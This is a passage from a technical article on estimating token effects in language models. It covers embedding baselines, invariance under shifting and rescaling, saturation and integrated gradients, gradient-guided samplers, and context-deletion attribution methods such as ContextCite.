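| Token that marks the end of a turn | 50.3 |

Training with the same reward for every token in a step gave 50.6%, so the end-of-turn marker was no better than treating all tokens alike. Wu and colleagues explain that this marker is closely tied to the completion of a response, which the reward model assesses, so inserting it adds a signal instead of removing one. The mean and the zero vector add no such signal, but the reward model was not trained on either as an input. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment measures how useful the rewards were for training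 and does not compare the estimates with the effects of actual deletions.

The estimated effect of moving a token $v$ to the mean embedding is $(\bar E - E_v)\cdot g$, where $\bar E$ is the mean of the rows of $E$. For DNA models, Majdandzic and colleagues recommend subtracting the mean entry from each entry of the one-hot gradient, which gives $(E_v - \bar E)\cdot g$ for $v$. At the token that is present, their corrected gradient therefore estimates the effect of replacing it with an average token, with the sign reversed.

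None of these substitutes is equivalent to deleting a token, which also moves every later token one position closer to the tokens before the gap. The estimates above change one vector and leave the others in place, so they omit any effect of this shift.

HotFlip's chains do include the shift, but they would work poorly for a language model. In a character model with separate slots for each word, a chain ends at the end of the word. In a language model, it would run to the end of the text, and the estimate would add up the predicted effects of replacing each later token with the next one. Each replacement is a full swap with its own error. Many of the swaps' true effects should cancel, since the text after the gap is the same text one place earlier, but their errors may not.

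### Shifting and stretching the embeddings

A model's embeddings are partly arbitrary. We can change them all and undo the change in the next layer, and the new model will give every text the same score as before, so the true effect of every token swap stays the same. If an estimate of that effect changes, it must be wrong for at least one of the two models.

**Adding a constant.** Add the same vector $c$ to every embedding, so that $E'_w = E_w + c$, and let the next layer begin by subtracting it, so that $s'(e) = s(e - c)$. Every token keeps its score, because $s'(E'_w) = s(E_w)$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $s'$ at $E'_v$ equals the gradient of $s$ at $E_v$, which is $g$. Therefore

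$$(E'_w - E'_v)\cdot g = (E_w - E_v)\cdot g, \qquad E'_v\cdot g = E_v\cdot g + c\cdot g .$$

The swap estimate stays the same, but gradient times input changes by $c\cdot g$. If $g$ is nonzero, gradient times input can therefore take any value, depending on the choice of $c$.

In the toy model, choosing $c$ = (−1.5, −0.5) moves "good" to the zero vector, and its gradient times input falls from 0.141 to 0. The one-hot entries of all four tokens fall by the same amount, to 0, −0.071, −0.141 and −0.283. These are the estimated effects of keeping "good" and of replacing it with "fine", "film" or "bad".

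Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, made this argument for images. They subtracted 1 from every pixel in a set of handwritten digits and adjusted the first layer of a network to compensate. The original and adjusted networks made the same predictions and had the same gradients, but gradient times input produced different maps for the two. They also used a drawing of a cat to construct a shift that would make the method return an explanation they had chosen beforehand.

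The same proof is a reason not to use the zero vector for deletion. A shift moves the token embeddings but not the zero vector, so it changes both the estimated and the true effect of moving to zero. The padding token and the mean embedding shift with the other embeddings, so estimates based on them stay the same. This is a reason to prefer them to the zero vector, but it isn't enough to identify a good substitute, because estimates based on the end-of-turn marker also stay the same.

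**Changing the coordinates.** Now multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix $A$, which may stretch or rotate the space, and let the next layer begin by multiplying by $A^{-1}$. The new score is $s'(e) = s(A^{-1}e)$, and the chain rule gives the new gradient $g' = (A^{-1})^{\top}g$. The swap estimate becomes

$$\big(AE_w - AE_v\big)\cdot g' = (E_w - E_v)^{\top}A^{\top}(A^{-1})^{\top}g = (E_w - E_v)\cdot g ,$$

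because $A^{\top}(A^{-1})^{\top} = (A^{-1}A)^{\top}$ is the identity matrix. The displacement stretches, the gradient shrinks to match, and their product stays the same. With $E_w$ left out, the same calculation shows that gradient times input does not change either.

The gradient's length usually does change, and so can the ranking of tokens by gradient length. Suppose the gradients at two positions are (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the second token seems twice as influential as the first. If $A$ multiplies the second coordinate of every embedding by 4, the gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the first token now seems twice as influential as the second, even though both models give the same score to every text.

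| Quantity | After adding a constant | After an invertible linear change |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | same | can change |
| Gradient times input | can change | same |
| A single one-hot entry | can change | same |
| Swap estimate | same | same |

Neither proof covers changes that add curvature to the score between tokens. For example, subtracting $e_2^2 - 0.25$ from the toy model's score again leaves the scores of all four tokens unchanged, but the gradient at "good" becomes (0.0707, −0.9293). The estimated effect of replacing "good" with "film" then goes from −0.141 to +0.859. The true effect is still −0.964, so the estimate now has the wrong sign.

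## Saturation and the case for integrated gradients

In the toy model, the estimates for swaps away from "good" were too small because the score is nearly flat there. Some researchers think this happens often in trained networks, and they average the gradient over a series of inputs instead of taking it at one. Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan, who proposed this method, illustrated the problem in 2017 with a network that has a single input:

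$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

ReLU returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise, so $f(x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 from there on. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, and $x$ must be responsible because nothing else changed. But the gradient at 2 is 0, so the first-order estimate of the effect of moving $x$ back to 0 is also 0, while the true effect is −1.

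Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call this saturation. The score has flattened out around the actual input, so a feature that matters has a small gradient. The word originally described a fault in training. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) used it for single units stuck on the flat part of their activation function, where hardly any gradient passes back to the layers below. In one of their networks, with five hidden layers, the top layer got stuck early and never recovered. Saturation around an input can occur even in a network that has learned its task well.

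In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) trained a network on discrete inputs, DNA sequences, to recognise those that contain both of the short patterns GATA and CAGATG. Gradient times input missed GATA, although the network's right answer depends on it. Their method, DeepLIFT, found both patterns by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

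### Dimmed images

Most of the original evidence for saturation comes from images. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It gave one photograph a probability of 0.9938 of showing a reflex camera. They scored each pixel by adding up the absolute gradients of its three colour channels, and most of the high-scoring pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those regions, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, which suggests that the gradient was a poor guide to what the network relied on.

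This is only one photograph, and the result doesn't show that the gradient was wrong as a measure of sensitivity. A tiny change to the background may well have affected the score more than an equally tiny change to the camera. But that wouldn't show that the prediction depended on the background.

To find out how common saturation is, they took 30 random images and multiplied all the pixel values in each by a number $\alpha$, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). The probability of the top class levelled off in every case, usually at about $\alpha = 0.2$. Some curves levelled off well below 1, and the logits levelled off too, so the softmax function's upper limit of 1 doesn't fully explain the saturation. The activations in the inner layers also levelled off. In the deepest layer they examined, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between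 the activations for the dimmed image and the original was below 0.01 once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.6.

A flat curve doesn't by itself show that the gradients are small. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve at $\alpha = 1$ is the sum of gradient times input over all pixels, and that sum can be close to zero because large positive and negative terms cancel. For the camera, at least, cancellation wasn't the whole explanation, because the average size of the gradients also fell almost to zero as $\alpha$ approached 1. Some of the flatness may also just be robustness to brightness, since a good classifier should recognise a camera in dim light. The score could then still be steep in other directions.

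Inception is accurate despite saturation, which needs explaining if saturation stalls training. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesize that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well. If so, gradients would be least informative about the features a network has learned best. The researchers do not test this hypothesis by measuring gradients during training.

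### The language experiment

The 2016 paper includes one experiment on a language model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network common before transformers) that predicted the next word in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Sundararajan and colleagues picked 20 random passages from the test data and had the model predict the word after the first ten in each. They multiplied all ten embeddings by the same $\alpha$ and plotted the probability of the next word against $\alpha$. In 19 passages, this probability started near zero, fluctuated and was flat by $\alpha = 1$. In the remaining passage, the predicted word was the placeholder for words outside the vocabulary, which had a substantial probability even at $\alpha = 0$.

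They then compared gradients with integrated gradients, their new method, on two sentences. In the first, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more".

| Word | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |
| Sum | 0.5322 | 0.0031 |

The gradient column has one signed number per word, so it presumably lists derivatives with respect to each word's $\alpha$, which are the same as gradient times input. On that reading, the entry for "more" implies that replacing its embedding with zeros would make "than" slightly more likely. That is hard to believe, since "more" is the obvious reason to expect "than". The softmax cannot be the cause of the small gradients here, because the derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit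 is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.249 in this case, close to its maximum of 0.25. The flatness must come from inside the network.

In the second sentence, the model predicted the second appearance of the company name "ual". Integrated gradients gave the largest share of the attribution to the first "ual", while the plain gradient ranked it below "after" and "news".

The experiment shows that an LSTM's predictions can stay flat when all the embeddings shrink together, and that the new method gave more intuitive answers for two sentences. It doesn't show that those answers were correct, because Sundararajan and colleagues didn't rerun the model with any words removed or replaced. LSTMs are also especially likely to saturate, because their gates use sigmoid and tanh functions. As Shrikumar and colleagues had noted, these functions have almost no gradient at high and low inputs, even when those inputs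 are significant.

### How the method works

Integrated gradients require a baseline, a reference input that is supposed to contain no information. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way. Let $e$ stand for all the embeddings of a text together and $e'$ for the baseline, with $e_t$ and $e'_t$ for the vectors at position $t$. For text, one usually adds up the coordinates that belong to the same token, as *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods for text classifiers, does. The attribution of token $t$ is then

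$$\text{IG}_t = (e_t - e'_t)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{e_t}\, s\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The first-order estimate of a deletion has the same form as integrated gradients, apart from its sign, but uses the gradient at the actual text instead of the average gradient. Integrated gradients also moves all the positions together, so the gradient for one token comes from versions of the text in which every other token has moved toward its baseline by the same proportion.

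The method's main attraction is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score of the text and the score of the baseline. To prove this, write the score along the path as a function of one variable, $h(\alpha) = s(e' + \alpha(e - e'))$. By the chain rule,

$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_t (e_t - e'_t)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}\, s\big(e' + \alpha(e - e')\big).$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the attributions. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left-hand side gives $h(1) - h(0)$. Therefore

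$$\sum_t \text{IG}_t = s(e) - s(e').$$

For the theorem, Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the score has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase function climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the derivative gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit and that have a derivative at almost every point of the path itself.

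In practice, one replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, each of which needs its own gradient. Completeness provides a check on the arithmetic. In the "than" example, the attributions add to 0.5322, which is more than the probability of 0.5307. The baseline's probability can't be negative, so the sum must be too high by at least 0.0015.

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) argued for integrated gradients from axioms, properties that they thought any attribution should have. One axiom, sensitivity, requires that if an input and its baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a nonzero attribution. Plain gradients violate this axiom. In the one-variable example, the gradient gives $x$ an attribution of 0 although the output changed from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give it an attribution of 1. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path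 and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1.

Integrated gradients always satisfy this axiom. A feature that is the same in the baseline and the input gets zero attribution, because the formula multiplies its average gradient by zero. By completeness, the attributions sum to the difference in score, so the feature that differs must get all of it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) explain in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone would not be enough for an arbitrary attribution method.

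### "Good" again

In the toy model, the path from the zero vector to "good" consists of the points (1.5$\alpha$, 0.5$\alpha$). The coordinates sum to 2$\alpha$, so the score is tanh 2$\alpha$. Both derivatives equal the slope of tanh at 2$\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Embedding | Score | Each derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | (0.375, 0.125) | 0.462 | 0.786 |
| 0.5 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.762 | 0.420 |
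| 0.75 | (1.125, 0.375) | 0.905 | 0.181 |
| 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.964 | 0.071 |

The average derivative over the whole path is

$$\int_0^1 \big(1 - \tanh^2 2\alpha\big)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12\tanh 2 = 0.482 .$$

The first coordinate therefore gets 1.5 × 0.482 = 0.723 and the second gets 0.5 × 0.482 = 0.241. They sum to 0.964, the difference between the score of "good" and the score of the zero vector. Gradient times input uses only the last row of the table and gives a total of 0.141.

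The result depends on the number of steps. The version in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* takes the gradient at the end of each step. With four steps, it gives 0.729 instead of 0.964. It gives 0.917 with 20 steps and 0.961 with 300.

Integration doesn't always change the result. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) studies networks that use functions such as ReLU and have no bias terms, the constants that a layer normally adds. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the gradient is the same everywhere along a line from zero. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline then equal gradient times input, and a single backward pass is enough to compute them. The one-variable example can saturate only because it contains constants.

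### What the attribution measures

The attribution of 0.964 is for moving from the zero vector to "good", which isn't a token swap. Replacing "good" with "film" also changes the score by 0.964, but only because "film" happens to have the same score as the zero vector. Replacing "good" with "bad" changes the score by twice as much.

The baseline can be a real token instead. If we integrate from "film" to "good" and leave the rest of the text unchanged, then by completeness the total equals the exact effect of the swap. But this is no use as a prediction, because it takes dozens of gradients to compute a number we could get from one forward pass on each text. Integration is useful only when several things change at once and we want to divide the total effect among them.

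*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs that computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, so its output is 1 if either input is 1. When both are 1, the gradient for each is 0, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Neither the gradient nor running the network with one input changed would show that the inputs matter. Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0) assign 0.5 to each.

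Suppose the inputs are two words of praise in a film review, either of which would be enough for a favourable verdict. The gradient's answer, 0, is correct for someone who wants to know what would happen if the author changed one of the words, but 0.5 is more helpful to someone who wants to know why the verdict is favourable at all. Shrikumar and colleagues nevertheless count the zeros as a failure both of gradients and of methods that change one input at a time.

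The division also depends on the path. Take the score $x_1x_2$ and move from (0, 0) to (1, 1). On the straight line, each input gets 0.5. If we instead raise $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, $x_1$ gets 0 and $x_2$ gets 1, because raising $x_1$ doesn't change the score while $x_2$ is 0. Both divisions are complete, since each adds up to 1, the total change in the score.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in 2017 that the straight line is the only path that always treats symmetric inputs equally. Lerma and Lucas disproved this by constructing curved paths that also do this, though they still recommend the straight line as the simplest choice. Lundstrom and colleagues found a problem with the broader claim that only path-based methods can satisfy a certain set of axioms. The 2017 paper took this result from economics, where it applies to sharing costs that never fall when demand rises. A network's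 score can fall as an input rises, and the claim is false for networks unless a further axiom is added.

### From images to text

The method was easier to justify for images, because a dimmed photograph is still a photograph and Inception had probably seen dark ones in training. Halving a token's embedding is the same as halving its one-hot vector, whose entries then add up to 0.5 instead of 1, so the result no longer represents a token. Normalisation, which many language models use to rescale vectors to a standard size before each layer, can also distort the path. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, explains that small embeddings can produce large gradients because the derivative of this step is inversely proportional to the vector's length. The gradient may therefore be large near the zero vector for reasons that have little to do with the token.

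Sundararajan and colleagues had already met inputs of this kind in 2016, in a network that predicts whether a molecule will be active against a given biological target. Its inputs are one-hot codes for atoms and bonds, so scaling them can produce inputs that match no real molecule, such as one with half a carbon atom. They argued that the network treats its inputs as real numbers, and that scaled inputs stay between 0 and 1 and so shouldn't be unusual for it. They also speculated that scaling up from a suitable baseline switches on the network's units one after another, so the path covers most of the events that contribute to a prediction. The network's ability to process such inputs doesn't show that its outputs for them are informative about molecules. Saturation was milder in this network than in Inception. The curves for 25 active molecules were flat only between about $\alpha = 0.9$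 and $\alpha = 1$.

Their 2017 paper recommends the zero vector as the baseline for text. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so a word with no importance would, in the limit, have an embedding of zero. They acknowledged that the zero vector isn't a valid input to a text model, whereas a black image is a valid input to an image model.

Some older embeddings provide good evidence for this. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, studied skip-gram, a method that learns word vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. They found that the squared length of a word's vector is almost proportional to how much the word reveals about its neighbours. "The", "in", "and" and "of" revealed least. But this relationship depends on the training method. According to *Zipfian Whitening* (2024),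 in another family of word embeddings, more frequent words have longer vectors, so "the" has one of the longest.

In many current language models, a token can have an embedding close to zero for a different reason. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 291 openly available models and found usable tokens with embeddings shorter than a millionth in 67 of them. Ordinary embeddings have lengths near 1. All 67 models keep separate matrices for input and output tokens. In such models, training commonly shrinks every input embedding slightly at each step, and only tokens that occur in the data get gradients that can counteract this. In one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, 251 tokens had embeddings this short, and none occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from its training data. In these models, the tokens nearest the zero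 vector are the ones that never occurred in training, and they include ordinary fragments of Telugu and Mongolian words.

With a zero baseline, the attributions depend on an arbitrary shift of the embeddings, as gradient times input does. After the shift that moves "good" to the zero vector, the path has no length, and the attribution falls from 0.964 to 0.

A baseline should also have a neutral score because, by completeness, the attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018) reports that a network for classifying molecules gave all-zero molecules a neutral score of 0.5 only when they made up two-thirds of each training batch, with half of them labeled 1 and half labeled 0.

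*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses the mask token as its baseline, which at least appeared in training, because the model learned to fill in masked words. Models that only predict the next token normally have no equivalent. Liu and colleagues, who developed Jacobian Scopes, tried integrating from zero in such models and concluded that it distorts the attributions.

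## The case for running the edited text

Integrated gradients divide the difference in a model's output between a text and a baseline among the tokens, but people often want to know what the model would do with a different text. They can find out by running the model on that text. In the toy model, one run on "film" shows that replacing "good" lowers the score by 0.964, without requiring a baseline or any assumptions about vectors between tokens. On this view, a token's effect is the change in output when the model runs on the edited text, and gradients only help to choose which edits to run.

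### What it would cost to run everything

A 200-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 allow about 25.6 million single-token swaps, and each needs its own forward pass. At 20 passes a second, running them all would take about 15 days. The swap formula estimates all of their effects from one forward and one backward pass, plus a multiplication by the embedding matrix. There are also about 330 trillion ways to swap two tokens at once, too many to run.

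Testing every deletion takes much less compute than testing every swap, because a 200-token prompt has only 200 tokens to delete, or perhaps a dozen sentences. Someone who wants to know which parts of a prompt matter can therefore often run every deletion, but finding the most damaging swap requires narrowing the search first.

### Screening and checking

One can use the gradient to rank all the swaps and then run the model on only the best candidates. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, used this method to search for small edits that make translation systems fail. They couldn't compute gradients for the commercial systems they attacked, so they trained models to imitate those systems. At each step, they took the 50 tokens with the best first-order estimates at every position, ran the imitation model on each edit and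 kept the edit that worked best. Then they tried the finished edits on the commercial systems. Changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a cry for help led Google's system to give the temperature as 22°C.

With 50 candidates per position, a 200-token prompt needs 10,000 runs per step instead of 25.6 million. Wallace, Stern and Song say they run the candidates because the first-order approximation is "imperfect", and that checking at least 10 per position is critical for strong results. Checking one would have been enough if the estimates had always put the best token first, so the gradient evidently produced a good shortlist but could not reliably identify the best token in it.

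Running the edited text catches false alarms, but it can't recover a good edit that was left off the shortlist. In the altered toy model from earlier, whose score has $e_2^2 - 0.25$ subtracted, all four tokens keep their scores, but the estimated effects of replacing "good" become −0.071 for "fine", +0.859 for "film" and +0.717 for "bad". Someone who wants to lower the score and has time for only one run would choose "fine" and get a drop of 0.202, missing the drop of 1.928 from "bad".

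Integrated gradients can also screen edits. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) applied them to edits of a model's internal activations rather than its text. They then undid selected edits one at a time and reran the later layers to measure each edit's effect. Within a typical response, the rank correlation between the attributions and the measured effects was 0.58 for one model and 0.68 for another. That is high enough to guide a search, but reruns are still needed to correct many of the estimates.

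### Samplers that correct the gradient's errors

In some applications, the check can correct the gradient's errors exactly. Grathwohl and colleagues designed their sampler, Gibbs-with-Gradients, to draw inputs $x$ with probabilities proportional to $e^{f(x)}$, where $f$ is a score. At each step, it proposes a change to one position. An efficient rule gives every possible new input $x'$ a weight of $e^{(f(x')-f(x))/2}$, which favours higher scores without making it too hard to move back. Computing the exact differences would require evaluating $f$ once for every possible change, so the sampler uses first-order estimates.

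It then evaluates $f$ at the proposed input and accepts the change with probability

$$\min\left(1,\; e^{f(x')-f(x)}\,\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

where $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ from $x$. If it rejects the change, it stays at $x$. The difference in scores here is exact, and the gradient enters only through $q$. If a poor estimate makes the sampler propose some change too often, $q(x'\mid x)$ is too large and the acceptance probability falls to compensate.

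The original toy model shows this. "Good" should come up 2.62 times as often as "film", because $e^{0.964}$ is 2.62. At "good", the gradient makes the three possible swaps look almost equally harmless, so the sampler proposes "film" 34% of the time, but it accepts only 65% of those proposals. At "film", it proposes "good" 57% of the time and always accepts. For every 100 visits to "film", there should be 262 visits to "good". The 100 visits to "film" produce 57 moves to "good", and the 262 visits to "good" produce 262 × 0.337 × 0.65 = 57 moves back, so the ratio stays at 2.62.

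Poor estimates therefore cost time but don't bias the sampler's long-run results. Grathwohl and colleagues prove a limit on this cost. Each step is at least $c$ times as efficient as a step that uses exact differences, with

$$c = e^{-\frac12 L D^2}.$$

Here $D$ is the length of the longest move the sampler may propose, and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change from place to place. The guarantee is only useful if the score is smooth and the moves are short. For a grid of weakly interacting binary variables, $c$ is 0.67. In the toy model, $L$ is 1.54 and the longest move, from "good" to "bad", has length $\sqrt{10}$, so $c$ is only 0.0005. The sampler may do much better than this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

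Language models are a harder case. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini et al., 2024) shows that three earlier gradient-based text samplers don't draw from the distributions they are supposed to. All three move through the space of embeddings and convert the result to tokens. One of them, MuCoLa, uses the gradients at each text but not the scores. Infinitely many score functions share the same gradients at every text, so MuCoLa would behave identically for all of them and can sample correctly for at most one.

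Du and colleagues instead propose tokens directly and add an exact accept-or-reject step. They report that proposing tokens from the raw first-order estimate gives an acceptance rate near zero, because its errors are extremely high over the whole embedding space. This is a severe test of the estimate, since the proposal rule exponentiates it. An estimate that is too high by 10 makes a token about 22,000 times too likely to be proposed, and one such token can crowd out all the good candidates, whereas in a shortlist of 50 it would take only one place.

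To address this, they penalized distance, so that the sampler mostly proposed tokens with nearby embeddings. With this change, it worked well on versions of GPT-2. When they asked for restaurant reviews about a given type of food, 99% of the samples were on topic, compared with 92% for the best earlier method, and the text was more fluent. Both the proposals and the accept step differed from earlier methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

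One gradient can also guide several changes at once, as in *A Langevin-like Sampler for Discrete Distributions* (2022). When Du and colleagues tried a sampler of this kind on text, it changed many tokens at a time while the text was still random, but proposed at most one change per step once sentences began to form.

### Removing parts of the context

People who want to explain an answer, rather than find a damaging edit, usually delete text. Suppose a model has answered a question $Q$ with a response $R$, using a context $C$ made up of sources $s_1, s_2, \ldots$, such as sentences or paragraphs. The leave-one-out score of a source is

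$$\tau_i = \log p(R\mid Q, C) - \log p(R\mid Q, C\setminus\{s_i\}),$$

the drop in the response's log-probability when one removes that source. Computing every score takes one run per source, plus one for the full context.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes several ways to run the edited texts with less computation. They are to reuse the computation for the text that precedes each deletion, remove whole paragraphs before testing individual sentences, and use a smaller model in place of a large one. The scores from a model with 8 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion. Together, these shortcuts can make the method more than 300 times faster.

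*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes many sources at once. It runs the model on random subsets of the context and fits a linear formula that predicts the response's probability from which sources are present. The formula's weights are the attribution scores. Since most responses depend on only a few sources, the fitting method sets most weights to zero, which reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Like a gradient, the formula is a linear approximation, but *ContextCite* fits it to the effects of removing whole sources rather than making tiny changes to embeddings.

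ContextCite and AttriBoT both compare their methods with the length of the embedding gradient. ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat gradient length on three datasets, and AttriBoT reproduced the exact leave-one-out results more faithfully than gradient length did. These comparisons favour the new methods because they score every method against the effects of removing text. They also test only the gradient's length, not the first-order estimate of a deletion's effect.

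Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, combine derivatives with real runs. They give each token a weight, from 0 (present) to 1 (masked), that fades it out of the model's attention, and differentiate the score with respect to these weights. One gradient gives a first-order estimate of every token's effect. This estimate can understate the effect of a deletion, so they also estimate higher-order terms along random directions. They then run the model exactly for the tokens whose estimates look least reliable. If the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, the number of runs depends on the desired accuracy, not the prompt's length.

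They tested 12 short passages on a model with a billion parameters, and they acknowledge that running all 12 deletions might have been faster. They also note that researchers have not agreed on what it means to partially remove a token, and that some definitions don't satisfy the condition in their theorem. Their definition masks the token but keeps its position in the sequence, so even a perfect estimate would be for a masked prompt, which isn't quite the same as a prompt without the token.

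### When either of two words is enough

Real edits can miss a word's contribution, a problem much like saturation. When either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one changes nothing, as in the two-input network that Shrikumar and colleagues described. The measurement is correct, but the deleted word may still have played a part in the original prediction.

Long documents repeat facts often enough for this to matter. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, checked 154 questions from a benchmark on long documents. For about 20% of them, a fact needed for the answer also appeared outside the marked evidence. They then selected questions with such copies, gave four models pages that included a copy, and masked either the marked evidence or every copy they knew of.

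| Model | Correct answers that survive masking the marked evidence, % | Correct answers that survive masking every known copy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86 | 31 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77 | 31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 76 | 20 |

Each row covers only 25 to 32 answers, but the gap is large for every model. When the fact appeared to be in only one place, 11–33% of correct answers stayed correct after that place was masked. Yuan and colleagues conclude that masking one passage tests whether that passage is necessary, while masking every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test can show which copy the model read.

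The natural response is to delete passages in groups, which works if one knows which passages belong together. Yuan and colleagues had a model search for the copies. Masking the copies it found cut survival to 32–38% in the three models they compared most fully, while masking the same amount of unrelated text made little difference. Without such a guide, there are too many groups to try, since even 20 sentences have more than a million subsets.

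Random removals cover some of these groups, but a linear formula can't express "either is enough". Suppose the score is 1 if at least one of two words is present and 0 otherwise, and that each word is present in half of the runs. The best linear fit gives each word a weight of 0.5, the same as integrated gradients gave the two inputs of Shrikumar and colleagues' network. It therefore detects both words, but it predicts that deleting one will lower the score by 0.5, when the score actually stays at 1. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on documents with copies, the marked evidence got about a third of the score it would have had without them. *SPEX* (2025) avoids this problem by fitting terms for combinations of words as well as single words. It relies on the important combinations being few and small, and *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs.

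Grouped deletions also can't remove what a model learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether the effect of removing a passage shows if a claim came from it. It scored methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Removing single passages scored 0.54 to 0.67 across six models, and removing the whole context only raised the range to 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. A model that learned a fact in training can repeat it after every copy is removed from the prompt, even if it took the fact from the prompt the first time.

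Large effects can mislead as well. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that removing the question from a prompt disrupts the answer regardless of the evidence. The question then gets most of the credit, which doesn't help someone who wants to know which document the answer came from.

### Unnatural texts and the choice of replacement

An edited text may be one that nobody would write. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes the concern that deleting tokens produces inputs unlike those in the training data. If the model processes such inputs differently from the original, the change in score reflects the damage to the sentence as well as the missing word. The same objection applies to vectors that lie between token embeddings. Some tests try to reduce the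 damage by setting randomly chosen embeddings to zero, but this replaces an odd text with an input that doesn't correspond to any text.

Replacing a token instead of deleting it can keep the sentence grammatical, but the measured effect then depends on the replacement. In the toy model, the effect of replacing "good" is −0.202, −0.964 or −1.928. All three numbers are correct because each measures a different change, so a token's effect has no single value until someone specifies the replacement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete their sources, but they call this a design choice and mention placeholders as an alternative.

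One can also average over replacements that would be plausible in context. ReAGent, one of the methods that Huang and Chan discuss, uses a second language model to suggest them. If $q(w)$ is the probability of each suggestion $w$, the average effect of replacing the original token $v$ is

$$\sum_w q(w)\,s(w) - s(v).$$

Suppose the second model suggests "fine" 60% of the time, "bad" 30% and "film" 10%. The average effect of replacing "good" is then −0.796. With equal probabilities it would be −1.031, so averaging avoids the choice of a single replacement, but the result depends on the choice of second model. Averaging also takes one run per suggestion, although the gradient can estimate the average in one step from the average of the suggested embeddings.

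Plausible replacements can also bring back the redundancy problem. In an article about the Golden Gate Bridge, a model filling the gap after "San" will nearly always produce "Francisco", so the average effect of replacing the word will be close to zero, no matter how much the prediction depends on the city. Excluding the original word would make the model produce "Diego" or "Antonio", which don't fit the rest of the article.

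## How well the linear estimate holds over a whole token swap

A first-order estimate replaces a run of the model, so its usefulness depends on how closely it matches the result of that run. The error has an exact expression, but it involves the curvature of the score at an unknown point between the two tokens' embeddings. Measuring the error in practice therefore requires comparing estimates with real runs.

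### The remainder

Let $\delta = E_w - E_v$ be the displacement from the old token to the new one, and let $H$ be the Hessian, the table of the score's second derivatives. If the score is smooth enough along the line between the two tokens, Taylor's theorem gives

$$s(E_w) - s(E_v) = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H(\xi)\,\delta ,$$

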